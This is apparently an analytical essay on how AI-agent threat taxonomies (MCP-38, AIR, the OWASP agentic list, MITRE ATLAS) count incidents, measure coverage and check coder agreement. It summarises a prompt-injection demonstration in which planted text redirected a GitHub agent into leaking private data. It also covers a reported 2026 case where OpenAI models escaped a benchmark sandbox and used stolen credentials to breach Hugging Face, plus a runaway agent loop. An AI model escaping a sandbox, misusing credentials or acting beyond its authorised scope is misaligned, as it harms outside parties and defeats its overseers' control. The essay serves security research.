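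It is often right to cite one incident for several categories, because an attack usually has several steps and a good report may document each of them. The GitHub demonstration supports MCP-20 because planted text redirected the agent, and MCP-24 because private data left through a tool. One way to check that these are separate observations is to imagine changing the incident. Confining the agent to one repository would have stopped the leak but not the injection, so the case would support MCP-20 but not MCP-24.

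MCP-12 and MCP-20 fail this check under their definitions in the summary table. The issue was outside text returned by a tool, so any change that removed the case from one category would also remove it from the other. For this pair, the case contains only one observation, which fits both categories because they overlap.

Even when an incident properly supports several categories, it doesn't provide several independent confirmations. Suppose each report has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If three categories cite three independent reports, the chance that all three reports are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, but if they all cite the same report, the chance that it is wrong is one in ten. The summary table cites the GitHub case as confirming MCP-20 in production and also as confirming MCP-24, so the mistake of treating a demonstration as a real theft affects both rows.

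A single case also can't show that its steps occur separately. The GitHub demonstration is good evidence that an injection can lead to a leak, but it provides little evidence about whether agents leak data through their tools without an injection.

The same problem arises when reviewers combine types of evidence. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 studies of attacks and 11 security benchmarks or test environments as evidence of what researchers have tested. Adding these gives 33, but ten of the 11 benchmarks are associated with studies among the 22, so only one comes from outside. Baek and colleagues describe the two groups as overlapping evidence, "not independent samples". Their taxonomy also reuses sources heavily, citing one survey of agent security, by Deng and colleagues, for at least six families of threat, from goal hijacking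 to manipulated tool responses.

Shen and colleagues could list each incident once, with the categories it supports beside it. Readers could then easily see which categories depend on the same incident, and a correction to an incident's account would apply to every category it supports.

### Five tools and ten categories

Shen and colleagues also compared five security tools against their own 38 categories. Some tools inspect servers before use, and others filter traffic while the agent runs.

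| Tool | Categories covered | Number | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI MCP Scanner | MCP-07, 08, 10, 33 | 4 | 34 |
| MCP-Scan | MCP-10, 13, 16, 25 | 4 | 34 |
| Akto MCP Proxy | MCP-07, 08, 24, 25 | 4 | 34 |
| Promptfoo MCP Proxy | MCP-04, 24, 25 | 3 | 35 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | MCP-07, 37 | 2 | 36 |

Adding up the rows gives 17 categories across the tools, but this total counts five of them more than once. MCP-07 and MCP-25 appear three times each, and MCP-08, MCP-10 and MCP-24 appear twice each. Removing the seven repeats leaves ten distinct categories: MCP-04, 07, 08, 10, 13, 16, 24, 25, 33 and 37.

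Shen and colleagues write that the five tools together cover "at most 18 of 38 categories". This is literally true, since their table lists ten distinct categories, but most readers will take 18 as roughly the result. The table's lists appear to be complete, because the number of uncovered categories given for each tool is exactly 38 minus the number listed. The figure of 18 may have come from adding the rows without removing repeats, which gives 17, but the paper doesn't include the calculation.

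The difference is large for anyone deciding what to buy, since eighteen categories would be 47% of the list and ten are 26%. The paper names seven categories that no tool covers, but the table shows 28.

Overlapping categories also affect this total. MCP-Scan gets credit for MCP-10 but not MCP-11, although both threats involve malicious instructions in tool manifests, which the paper describes MCP-Scan as detecting. A filter that removed hidden instructions wherever the model reads them would add MCP-11, MCP-12 and MCP-20, raising coverage from 10 categories to 13. If the list combined those three threats and MCP-10 into one category, the same filter would add nothing to the total, because that category would already be counted as covered.

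### More codes than incidents

In AIR, Kumar and colleagues attached 964 codes from the OWASP agentic list to the 451 records within that list's scope, an average of 2.14 per record. Of these records, 101 have one code, and the other 350 have a total of 863, or about 2.5 each.

Adding up the codes can distort a ranking in several ways. The simplest is confusing a code's share of the records with its share of all codes assigned. A code that appeared on 200 records would be on 44% of the records but make up only 21% of the codes assigned, and someone could call either figure the code's share.

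Summing also gives more weight to records with more codes, so a record with four codes adds four times as much to the total as a record with one. Complicated attacks tend to qualify for more codes, and so do attacks reported in detail, because each code needs support from a source. A category could therefore rank higher because its cases are better documented.

Some codes also tend to occur together. Under AIR's rules, the GitHub demonstration qualifies for both ASI01 (agent goal hijack) and ASI02 (tool misuse), as would many other cases in which an attacker redirects an agent that has tools. If these two codes had the highest totals, readers might conclude that agents have two leading problems, even though both totals came mostly from the same cases.

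Kumar and colleagues warn against using the totals to rank risks or estimate how common they are. They intend the codes for finding cases and checking what a set of tests covers. The wording on the registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), is less cautious. It says the data can turn claims, such as the claim that goal hijack accounts for most agent incidents in the wild, into "a query, not an opinion".

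Anyone counting the records with ASI01 has to decide whether to include secondary codes. When records carry several codes, saying that a category accounts for most incidents is also less informative than it sounds, because several categories can do so at once. AIR has enough codes that four categories could each appear on more than half of its 451 records, since that takes only 4 × 226 = 904 codes.

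The website also describes a taxonomy of 17 categories that Enkrypt AI maps to six other frameworks and sets of rules, including the OWASP list, MITRE ATLAS and the EU's AI Act. One decision about how to categorize a record can therefore place it in all six. If a type of incident then seems important across all six, the apparent agreement may come entirely from that one decision.

### What each way of counting loses

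The main alternatives can rank the categories quite differently. Suppose a registry has 11 records. In four, an attacker hijacked an agent, which then misused its tools, so these records have ASI01 as their main code and ASI02 as a second. In two, an agent misused its tools without a hijack (ASI02 only). The other five involve a malicious component (ASI04 only).

| Category | All codes | Primary label only | Fractional count |
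|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| ASI04 Supply chain | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 11 | 11 |

Tool misuse ranks first if we count all codes, last if we count primary labels, and second if we use fractions.

Giving each record one primary label makes the category counts add up to the number of records, but the counts leave out every other mechanism in the record. A search of this registry for tool misuse by primary label would find two of the six cases. The counts also depend on how people choose the label, because two teams could reasonably disagree about whether to use the cause, the entry point or the harm. In AIR, the primary label is the first code in the record's list. Codes that a curator had already assigned keep their order and the rules add theirs afterwards, but many records have only codes from the rules. A ranking by primary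 label would therefore mix a curator's judgement with the order that the rules produce.

Fractional counting gives each code in a record with k codes a weight of 1/k. This includes secondary mechanisms and keeps the total equal to the number of records, but a planted instruction that caused the whole incident gets the same weight as a minor consequence. The weights also change when somebody adds a code, even if nobody has learned anything new about the incident.

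Fractional counting also doesn't correct for overlapping categories, so splitting a threat into near-duplicates raises its share. If the GitHub case were coded as MCP-17, MCP-20 and MCP-24, it would count as one third injection. If a coder added MCP-12, as that code's summary definition allows, each code would get a quarter, and the two injection categories together would get half.

A union count includes each item once if it belongs to any category in a stated group. In the example, six records involve a hijack or tool misuse, although the two categories have ten codes between them. The ten distinct categories covered by the five security tools are also a union. A union is the right way to count how many cases or categories fall within a group, but it can't rank the group's members, and it hides repetition that may be useful. Three of the five tools cover command injection by different methods.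 A company that used both a scanner before installation and a filter at runtime would have two chances to catch an attack, but the union would count command injection only once.

A registry could publish how many records carry each pair of codes, which would recover much of the information a union loses. The ten OWASP categories form only 45 pairs. Readers of AIR could then see whether ASI01 and ASI02 mostly describe the same records.

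The most thorough alternative is to stop putting different kinds of description in one list. Baek and colleagues describe a threat along four separate dimensions, which they write as

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

S is the part of the system the attack affects, such as memory or tools. B is the boundary where hostile information enters or spreads, such as the one between an agent and a tool. P is the security property the attack violates, such as confidentiality. A is the architecture in which researchers have tested the threat, such as a single agent or a hierarchy of agents.

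In the GitHub case, which had a single-agent architecture, the hostile text crossed the boundary between agent and tool, affected the agent's reasoning and tool use, and violated confidentiality. A researcher no longer has to choose between indirect injection and leak as the label, because the two belong to different dimensions. The researcher could count how many attacks entered through tools and how many exposed private data without adding the two numbers together.

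Baek and colleagues state that their scheme doesn't encode sequence or causation, so it can't show that the injection led to the leak. Each dimension also allows several labels, so double counting can still occur within one. Their main table summarises families of threats, and the labels in a row may not all come from the same attack. If a row lists two boundaries and two architectures, readers can't assume that anyone tested all four combinations.

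The threat families still overlap. Baek and colleagues define indirect prompt injection to include hostile instructions in tool responses, but they have another family for compromised tools that return hostile information. A malicious tool response could belong to both.

An older approach replaces categories with the conditions an attack needs. *Vulnerabilities Analysis* (Bishop, 1999) proposed breaking vulnerabilities into small "primitive conditions". Bishop hypothesized that preventing these conditions would prevent vulnerabilities, including ones nobody had found yet. *Tree Approach to Vulnerability Classification* (Engle, Whalen and colleagues, 2006) arranged such conditions in a tree, from general to specific, so that a vulnerability could belong to several classes without ambiguity.

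For the GitHub case, the conditions might be that an outsider's text reached the model, the model followed it, the agent could read private repositories, and it could publish what it found. Each condition can be checked with a yes-or-no question, and removing any one would have stopped the leak. Listing conditions helps people who design defences see where they could intervene. But it requires more detail than assigning a category does, and public reports often lack that detail.

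## Measuring coverage and finding what is missing

A list of threats can count some of them twice and still omit others. Coverage is the share of threats that a list includes, out of all those it is supposed to cover. MCP-38 is called "comprehensive" in its full title, and whether it is depends on what that total contains. In their comparison of frameworks, Shen and colleagues rate the coverage of the two OWASP top tens as "partial" and that of ATT&CK as "indirect". For MCP-38, their own list, they write "38 enumerated categories", which gives its length rather than its coverage.

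### Four sets to measure against

| What the taxonomy should cover | Can anyone measure it? | What may be missing even at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Elements of a protocol | Yes, for a stated version | Further threats to the same element, and flaws in code or deployment |
| Entries of another framework | Yes, for a stated edition | Anything the other framework omits |
| Recorded incidents | Yes, for a stated collection and date | Events that nobody recorded |
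| All threats, including unknown ones | No | Nothing, but nobody could confirm it |

Shen and colleagues define comprehensiveness by the first of these sets, since they say they examined every normative feature of the MCP specification. Their published breakdown lists 13 elements, from consent prompts to the environment where code runs. A reader could test the claim by listing every element of the specification and marking those that have at least one threat. Even if every element had one, the list could still be missing other threats to the same elements. Several of the 38 threats come from the tool manifest alone, and the method has no rule for when to stop looking for more.

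The paper's evaluation then switches to the second set and reports how well the list covers framework entries. This is weak evidence when the list draws on those frameworks. Recorded incidents are a better test because they can include things that neither the protocol's designers nor the frameworks' writers thought of.

A taxonomy with vague categories can easily cover a high share of the incidents in any set. One with the single entry "an agent does something harmful" would cover every harmful incident but be useless. A coverage figure therefore needs to come with some indication of how specific the categories are.

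### What ends up under "other"

Kumar and colleagues classified the same 487 records in AIR under two schemes. Under the OWASP agentic list, 36 records (7%) are out of scope and the rest each have at least one code. Their own scheme sorts records by how the event started. It has eight families, including indirect prompt injection, malicious component, physical environment and "other", which holds 113 records (23%).

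Several categories in the OWASP list are broad, so we can't conclude that it covers agent incidents better. ASI10, for instance, applies whenever an agent behaves harmfully outside its intended function, regardless of how the behavior began. To assign an incident to one of the families, a coder must know how it began, and public reports often leave that out.

A record can land in a residual category because the scheme has no name for its mechanism, which is a real gap, or because the source is too vague to support any named category. The software can also miss a match, since AIR derives the families from free-text descriptions by fixed rules, and an unusual phrase could send an ordinary case to "other". The size of the residual doesn't distinguish between these reasons, so someone has to read the records, which is possible because AIR keeps the original wording. If 30 of the 113 records described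 the same mechanism, that would be a strong case for adding a ninth family, but if most of them were vague, the remedy would be better reports.

An out-of-scope label, by contrast, records a decision that the taxonomy was never meant to cover the case. But the boundary is not always obvious. AIR contains 44 records of non-generative systems that act in the physical world, and only 36 records in total are out of scope. At least eight of the 44 therefore received an OWASP code.

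An empty residual category can also be a bad sign. If a form has no "other" box, coders must choose the nearest category, and the results will show complete coverage even if the incidents fit their categories poorly.

### Searching for threats missing from ATLAS

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in MITRE ATLAS by searching other sources. They collected 93 threats, of which 26 came from incidents in ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from peer-reviewed papers. They also examined 854 machine-learning repositories from GitHub and a database of security advisories for Python packages. They used a system built on GPT-4o to retrieve passages from more than 300 articles and extract the attackers' methods, the vulnerabilities, and the stage of development or use at which each attack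 occurs.

They report several threats that ATLAS did not cover. The main ones are theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces, leakage of memorised training data, and attacks that use a model's own preferences. In the last, the attacker repeatedly asks the model to compare candidate prompts and uses the answers to improve the next attempt.

A threat found in a paper can still be an example of a technique that ATLAS lists, so the 67 of 93 threats (72%) that came from outside ATLAS were not necessarily missing from it. The count also mixes units, because a paper usually describes a specific attack and an ATLAS technique describes a general method. In their background section, Foundjem and colleagues describe stealing a model through repeated queries as one of the standard types of attack on machine learning, so the gap they found for this attack may be a missing variant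 or example.

The most frequent problems in the repositories were denial of service, improper input validation and buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. These are ordinary software flaws that other lists already describe, so it is reasonable to leave them out of a catalogue of attacks on AI. The extracted data also seem to need checking by hand. The summary of results, for example, lists GPT-2 as a convolutional neural network, but it is a transformer.

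ATLAS was changing while researchers measured it. Version 5.0.0 of MITRE ATLAS had 33 case studies, according to its notes, and Vectra AI reports 42 by November 2025. Foundjem and colleagues used 26 in their December paper, so they worked from an older version or a selection. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. Cunningham and Dotter report that a project with industry partners added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The project's latest phase ended in April 2026, but some of the additions probably predate the December paper. Their account emphasises agents and language models in general and doesn't mention any of the three main gaps, so it is not evidence that ATLAS has closed them.

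The additions do affect MCP-38. Shen and colleagues compared their candidates with ATT&CK, which they say "cannot express" attacks that work through the meaning of text, but they did not include ATLAS in the comparison. By then, ATLAS already had techniques for poisoning an agent's context and for discovering an agent's tool definitions. The second looks much like MCP-34, in which an attacker reads tool manifests to learn what a target can do. Zenity, the security company that developed these techniques with MITRE, describes another in which an attacker gets an agent to send data out through a tool that can write, such as one that creates documents or emails. That is close to MCP-24 and to what happened in the GitHub demonstration. A threat can therefore look new because the comparison left out the framework most likely to contain it.

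The remark about ATT&CK is also out of date. 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, reports that version 20, published on 13 October 2026, added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents. Any statement that a framework lacks something therefore needs a version number and a date.

Incidents can also expose gaps more directly. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped incidents involving the agent framework OpenClaw to ATLAS. The team found techniques that ATLAS lacked and identified "chokepoints", the steps that many of the attacks depended on. Blocking one of these steps helps a defender more than adding another technique to the list.

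### A benchmark with 1,054 cases and one way in

The same method can show what a set of tests leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared AIR with InjecAgent, a benchmark that measures whether agents follow instructions hidden in the output of their tools. InjecAgent pairs each of 17 tools that a user might call with each of 62 attacks, which gives 1,054 cases.

AIR defines twelve "surfaces", the kinds of system involved in an event, such as coding agents, memory stores and consumer chatbots. InjecAgent runs its cases in a generic test program, so Kumar and colleagues chose surfaces based on the kind of product each tool would belong to in practice. They assigned 434 cases to enterprise assistants, 434 to browser agents and the remaining 186 to coding agents.

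The benchmark thus covers three of the twelve surfaces. That count depends on the mapping, because a literal reading would put all 1,054 cases under "agent framework" and reduce the count to one. One of the twelve surfaces is "other", which no benchmark could meaningfully cover.

The result for triggers is firmer. Every InjecAgent case starts with an attacker's instruction in a tool response, so the benchmark covers one of AIR's eight families of starting events. Adding another hundred attacks would produce 1,700 more cases, but the benchmark would still cover only one family. It doesn't test for anything like the 92 AIR records in which no attacker supplied any input.

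InjecAgent is designed to test indirect injection, so its limited scope isn't a fault, but a good score on it isn't evidence that an agent is safe in general. An agent could resist the attacks in all 1,054 cases and still delete a company's database because it misunderstood a request to tidy up.

The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 harmless tasks and 629 security cases, but Kumar and colleagues say it still consists of constructed attacks. AgentHarm tests whether agents refuse harmful requests, so it also assumes that somebody wants to do harm. To test for failures without an attacker, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the means of recovery. For example, a tester could give an agent a routine task on a system with a half-finished backup and see whether the agent notices.

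They also warn against using AIR's record counts to decide which tests matter most. The 92 records show that a kind of failure exists and that InjecAgent omits it, but not how many tests it should have.

### Failures without an attacker

In 82 of the 92 records with no adversary, the agent itself took the harmful action. Kumar and colleagues' examples include destructive commands, unrequested publication, and failures in controlling physical machines.

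Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case reported by the security firm Mandiant. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls to an online service in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the loop disrupted the company's business transactions.

MCP-33 (resource exhaustion) describes almost exactly this outcome. Its examples include endless loops of tool calls and repeated use of high-cost services, and its remedies include a per-session spending limit and a circuit breaker that stops repetitive calls. Either remedy might well have saved the company most of the money. But the definition begins with attackers who craft prompts to trap the agent, so a strict coder would have to exclude this case.

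Under AIR's rules for the OWASP agentic list, the case fits ASI02 (tool misuse), which requires only that an agent use a legitimate tool unsafely within its privileges. ASI08 (cascading failures) may also apply because the fault spread to other transactions. Neither rule mentions an attacker, but the rule for ASI01 (goal hijack) does, so ASI01 would not apply.

The lists differ because they answer different questions. Shen and colleagues asked what an adversary could do, so their list covers accidents only where they resemble attacks. This omission matters most when someone uses the list to investigate an incident, because an investigator whose categories all involve attackers may spend days looking for a malicious prompt that never existed.

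### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

A fair test of a taxonomy uses events from after its publication, which the taxonomy could not have been written to fit. In July 2026, four months after MCP-38 appeared, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox during a cybersecurity benchmark, exploited a previously unknown flaw, and used stolen credentials to run code on Hugging Face's production systems. No human directed the attack. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report from August. Several models were running with reduced safeguards, and an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of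 the attack. The agents also compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure.

The incident appears to have had limited consequences for Hugging Face. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, the company found no evidence of changes to its public models or packages, and says the only customer content involved was five datasets that seem to relate to cybersecurity benchmarks.

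The table compares these accounts with the most plausible categories, using MCP-38's definitions and AIR's wording of the OWASP entries.

| Category | What it requires | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-02 Credential theft | An attacker gets credentials by manipulating an agent | Partial: the agents used stolen credentials, but on their own initiative |
| MCP-32 Lateral movement | A compromised MCP server reaches into other systems | Partial: the agents moved between systems themselves |
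| MCP-35 Agent logic drift | An attacker gradually shifts an agent's goals | No: nobody manipulated the agents |
| MCP-36 Multi-agent context hijacking | A compromised agent poisons the context it shares with others | Doubtful: several models took part, but no outsider had taken one over |
| MCP-37 Sandbox escape | Code from a model escapes the sandbox of an MCP server | Good, if the agents ran their code through such a server |
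| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | An attacker's content redirects the agent | No |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Someone or something abuses credentials | Yes |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Code runs where it should not, including after a sandbox escape | Yes |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | A fault spreads to other agents or workflows | Arguable: hundreds of agents joined in |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent acts harmfully outside its authorised scope | Yes |

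The OWASP list covers the incident fairly well. Its ASI10 entry describes the central fact, that the agents did something harmful nobody had authorised. MCP-38 has a category for the escape and partial matches for several later steps, but no category for an agent that starts an attack by itself.

Somebody who looked up ASI10 in the cross-mapping between the lists would miss MCP-37, the best match. Shen and colleagues link ASI10 only to MCP-35, which requires manipulation, and MCP-38, which concerns missing logs. At least part of the agents' activity did leave a record, since OpenAI could describe the break-in in a technical report.

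The answer also depends on when the coder labelled the incident. The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem came out on 27 July and describes "an OpenAI model". A coder who relied on it would have had little reason to consider ASI08 or MCP-36, because OpenAI did not report that several models were involved until a month later. The registry entry for a major incident should therefore record which account the labels are based on, and somebody should recheck the labels when a better account appears.

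An incident's classification can also depend on whose viewpoint is used. OpenAI had no outside attacker, so from its side this was a no-adversary failure, but Hugging Face was attacked by OpenAI's agents. MITRE ATLAS's evidence levels raise a similar difficulty. ATLAS calls a technique "demonstrated" if it worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor used it in a real incident. The Hugging Face break-in was a real incident, but it isn't clear that an agent taking a cybersecurity test counts as a threat actor.

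### A gap or a limit of scope

A missing category is a gap if the taxonomy's stated purpose includes the threat. If the purpose excludes the threat, the omission is a limit of scope, and critics can reasonably object only that the limit is unwise or unclear to readers.

Most of what MCP-38 misses in the Hugging Face incident is outside its scope. The list covers threats to systems that use one protocol, and an agent's decision to attack another company doesn't depend on how it connects to its tools. Recorded Future also notes that the techniques, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, stealing credentials and moving between systems, were largely familiar from attacks by people. A catalogue of techniques could describe most of the individual steps. The agents were new in carrying them out without a person in charge, and such a catalogue has no natural place for that.

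The runaway accounting agent is closer to a gap. An agent that reaches its tools through MCP can get stuck in a loop without an attacker, but MCP-33 names only attackers as the cause. The entry already recommends the right defences, so Shen and colleagues could fix this without adding a category by changing "attackers can trigger" to "an attacker or a fault can trigger". The same change would suit several other entries, including those on excessive permissions.

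The paper doesn't state that its list excludes accidents. The assumption that harm comes from an attacker appears in the question that Shen and colleagues asked of each surface, where a reader who turns straight to the 38 entries won't see it. Limiting a security list to attackers is defensible, since many security teams leave accidents to reliability engineering and a list that covered both might become unmanageable. But a sentence at the start of the list, saying that it covers harm caused by attackers and omits accidents, would prevent most misunderstandings.

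A single famous incident can expose an omission, but measuring coverage would require a random sample of incidents from after March 2026. Somebody would have to set the rules for a match in advance and report the share of incidents that fit. If all 60 incidents in a sample fit, the true share of misfits in the collection they came from would probably be below about 5%. This estimate uses a standard approximation, which puts the upper limit of a 95% interval at 3/n when none of n cases fails. With only ten incidents, the exact limit would be around 26%, so a perfect score on a handful of cases is very weak evidence of good coverage.

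### Estimating what nobody recorded

All of these tests use recorded events. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, and they solve it with capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch a second sample and count how many are marked.

For incidents, two collections take the place of the two catches. Suppose collection A has 200 incidents, collection B has 150, and 60 appear in both. B has found 60 of A's 200, or 30%. If B finds 30% of all incidents, its 150 must be 30% of the total, which is therefore 500. In general,

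N = (a × b) / m = (200 × 150) / 60 = 500

where a and b are the sizes of the collections and m is the number they share. Together the collections hold 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different incidents, so the estimate implies that both missed another 210.

The calculation assumes that an incident's presence in A makes it neither more nor less likely to be in B. Shared sources break this assumption. Suppose 1,000 incidents happened but only 500 reached the press, and both teams work entirely from press reports. A finds 40% of the reported incidents and B finds 30%. If they search independently, they should share 500 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 60. The formula again gives 500, the number that reached the press. The other 500 could not enter either collection, and the overlap would be the same if there were 5,000 unreported incidents.

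Copying between collections lowers the estimate further. If B's editors import another 40 incidents from A, B grows to 190 and the overlap to 100, so the estimate falls to (200 × 190) / 100 = 380. The collections now look more complete, although the true number of incidents hasn't changed. If B takes all its incidents from A, as the MIT AI Incident Tracker does from the AI Incident Database, the overlap equals the size of B and the formula returns the size of A, which would mean A had missed nothing.

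Other errors push the estimate up. If whoever compares the collections fails to recognise 20 of the 60 shared incidents, perhaps because one team recorded a campaign and the other recorded its separate events, the estimate becomes (200 × 150) / 40 = 750. Different rules for which incidents to include have the same effect. A collection of security disclosures and a collection of news stories may share very few incidents, and the formula would then produce a very large estimate of the number missing from both.

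An estimate from two real collections could therefore be too high or too low, although shared sources are probably the larger problem. Many incident databases draw on the same newspapers and advisories, and on one another. With three or more collections, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between them and correct for it. They still can't correct for events that no collection could have found, such as a leak that a company noticed, fixed and kept quiet.

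AIR's 115 duplicates are even less suitable. Kumar and colleagues removed them as surplus after pooling the candidates from all their channels, so the count doesn't measure the overlap between two separate searches and doesn't provide a, b or m for the formula. Someone could reconstruct the overlaps from the published mapping of candidates to records, but the channels included other incident databases and were not random samples. Kumar and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about undisclosed events from the duplicates.

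Even an accurate estimate of missing incidents would not measure missing threats. The 210 unseen incidents in the first example might all be ordinary prompt injections, or one might involve something that no taxonomy mentions. A related method, the Good–Turing estimate, comes closer by estimating the chance that the next incident involves an unseen mechanism. It divides the number of mechanisms seen exactly once by the number of incidents. If 200 incidents include eight mechanisms that each appear once, the chance is about 8/200, or 4%. This estimate applies only if the next incident comes from the same stream of reports, and it changes when somebody splits or merges the categories. It also assumes that attackers and products stay the same, which is a poor assumption for AI agents.

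## Testing whether the categories can be applied consistently

Every coverage figure depends on how someone sorted the incidents into categories. If another person would have sorted them differently, the figure reflects the coder's judgment as much as the taxonomy. Researchers can check this by giving the same incidents to several people and comparing their labels. MCP-38, AIR and the OWASP agentic list come without such a comparison, although their makers checked them in other ways.

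### Four things that people call validation

The word "validated" can refer to any of these checks:

- **Expert review.** People who know the field read the list and comment on it. They can spot a missing threat or a poor remedy, but a definition that reads well may still be hard to apply to a messy report.
- **Consistent use.** Several people label the same incidents without consulting one another, and somebody compares the results.
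- **Fit to new cases.** Somebody applies the list to incidents that its makers had not seen and counts those that no category fits.
- **Usefulness for a decision.** People do a task better with the list than without it. For example, two groups of engineers could look for planted flaws in the same system, with only one group using the list.

A taxonomy can pass some of these checks and fail others. For instance, people could apply a taxonomy with only one very vague category with perfect consistency, but it wouldn't help anyone decide anything.

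| Check | MCP-38 | AIR | OWASP agentic list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None reported | A second person checked every record | A review board and a public consultation |
| Consistent use | None reported | Not measured | None reported |
| Fit to new cases | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Usefulness for a decision | A comparison with five security tools | A comparison with one benchmark | Reports of adoption |

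Shen and colleagues call their 38 threats "validated" because each one supposedly passed their evidence filter. They also say they validate the list's coverage by mapping it to the OWASP lists, but this check is largely circular because they used the OWASP lists to build their own.

The entries in the last row of the table are weak evidence of usefulness. The tool comparison shows what five products miss if one accepts the list, but not whether using the list makes a team safer. AIR's comparison with InjecAgent suggests which tests to add, though Kumar and colleagues don't report whether those tests would find new failures. The evidence for OWASP is that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft refer to its earlier work on agents, so they presumably find it convenient.

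*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a study by Microsoft engineers, comes closer to testing whether a taxonomy is useful. The engineers sorted 156 serious failures of a service that runs language models into four root causes. They credit the taxonomy with guiding several fixes, such as sending requests to machines with spare capacity, and report quicker recovery. But they had no comparison group, and engineers who kept seeing the same failures might well have fixed them without a taxonomy.

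### How OWASP chose and ranked its entries

The OWASP GenAI Security Project describes the agentic list as the work of hundreds of contributors, who dealt with thousands of comments on an early public draft. An expert review board, with members from organisations including NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft's AI Red Team, then provided further oversight. Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, adds in the slides for *Agentic Security* that the consultation included banks, Airbus and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. According to the slides, the ten risks build on the project's existing work, including an earlier taxonomy of 15 agentic threats, and combine real incidents with expert views.

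The launch post and slides don't explain how the contributors cut a longer list to ten entries, or why ASI01 comes before ASI02. They mention no vote, score or ranking rule. A reader can reasonably conclude that many informed people found the ten entries sensible, but can't tell how close any other entry came to being included.

The incidents don't show how the entries should be ranked either. The launch post names an incident for six of the ten entries, such as EchoLeak for ASI01 and the Replit deletion for ASI10. It names none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09, yet says of the whole list that "These are not theoretical risks". The slides' examples for those four entries seem invented, such as one in which a defence agent raises a false alarm and other agents shut down the network. Some of the named incidents are demonstrations, and a single example can't show how common a risk is.

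OWASP used a more explicit method for the 2026 edition of its separate LLM list. ReversingLabs reports that the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. The project then used software classifiers to identify 6,639 records with enough detail to sort. OWASP compared these records with the practitioners' vote, which had been the only basis for earlier editions.

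This is an improvement, but it makes the ranking depend partly on how consistently the classifiers apply the categories. The method also leaves out 1,075 records, or 14%, because they lack detail, and some risks may produce vague reports more often than others. Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted by the OWASP GenAI Security Project, says that expert judgement and the record agree most clearly on excessive agency. That may be because the risk is common, but a classifier that applies the category broadly would produce the same result. To find out which explanation is right, somebody would have to label a sample of the records by hand and compare those labels with the software's.

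### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of consistency is the share of incidents on which two coders agree. Its weakness is that coders can agree often without reading carefully, particularly if one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each coder kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce.

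Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into "prompt injection" and "other", with these results:

| | Coder B: injection | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: injection** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Coder A: other** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 incidents, which sounds excellent. But each coder uses "injection" 90% of the time, so they would both choose it by chance in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, and both choose "other" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and

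κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The table shows why kappa is so much lower than the raw agreement. At least one coder chose "other" for 15 incidents, and the coders agreed on only five of those. The labels are therefore poor for studying incidents that were not injections.

If each coder had instead used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 90 matches would give a kappa of 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of incidents as well as on the definitions. A taxonomy could score badly on a collection made up mostly of prompt injections and well on a more varied one, so a published kappa is hard to interpret without the table of labels used to calculate it.

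### When an incident has several codes

The calculation assumes one label per incident, but the in-scope records in AIR average 2.14 OWASP codes each. If one coder chooses ASI01 and ASI02 and the other adds ASI03, a strict comparison counts this as a complete disagreement. The Jaccard index gives partial credit by dividing the number of codes both coders chose by the number at least one of them chose, here 2/3, or 0.67.

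AIR and OWASP appear to classify the GitHub demonstration differently. Under AIR's rules, it qualifies for ASI01 and ASI02, but not for ASI04 (supply chain). OWASP's launch post gives a "GitHub MCP exploit", apparently the same case, as its example of ASI04. The Jaccard index between the two sets of codes is zero if OWASP would assign only ASI04, and 0.67 if it would also assign ASI01 and ASI02.

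The Jaccard index does not correct for chance agreement. Two coders who each pick two codes at random from a list of ten would score about 0.14 on average, and with a list of 38 they would score about 0.04. Real coders don't pick at random, but if both attach ASI01 to nearly every report, their score rises regardless of what the reports say.

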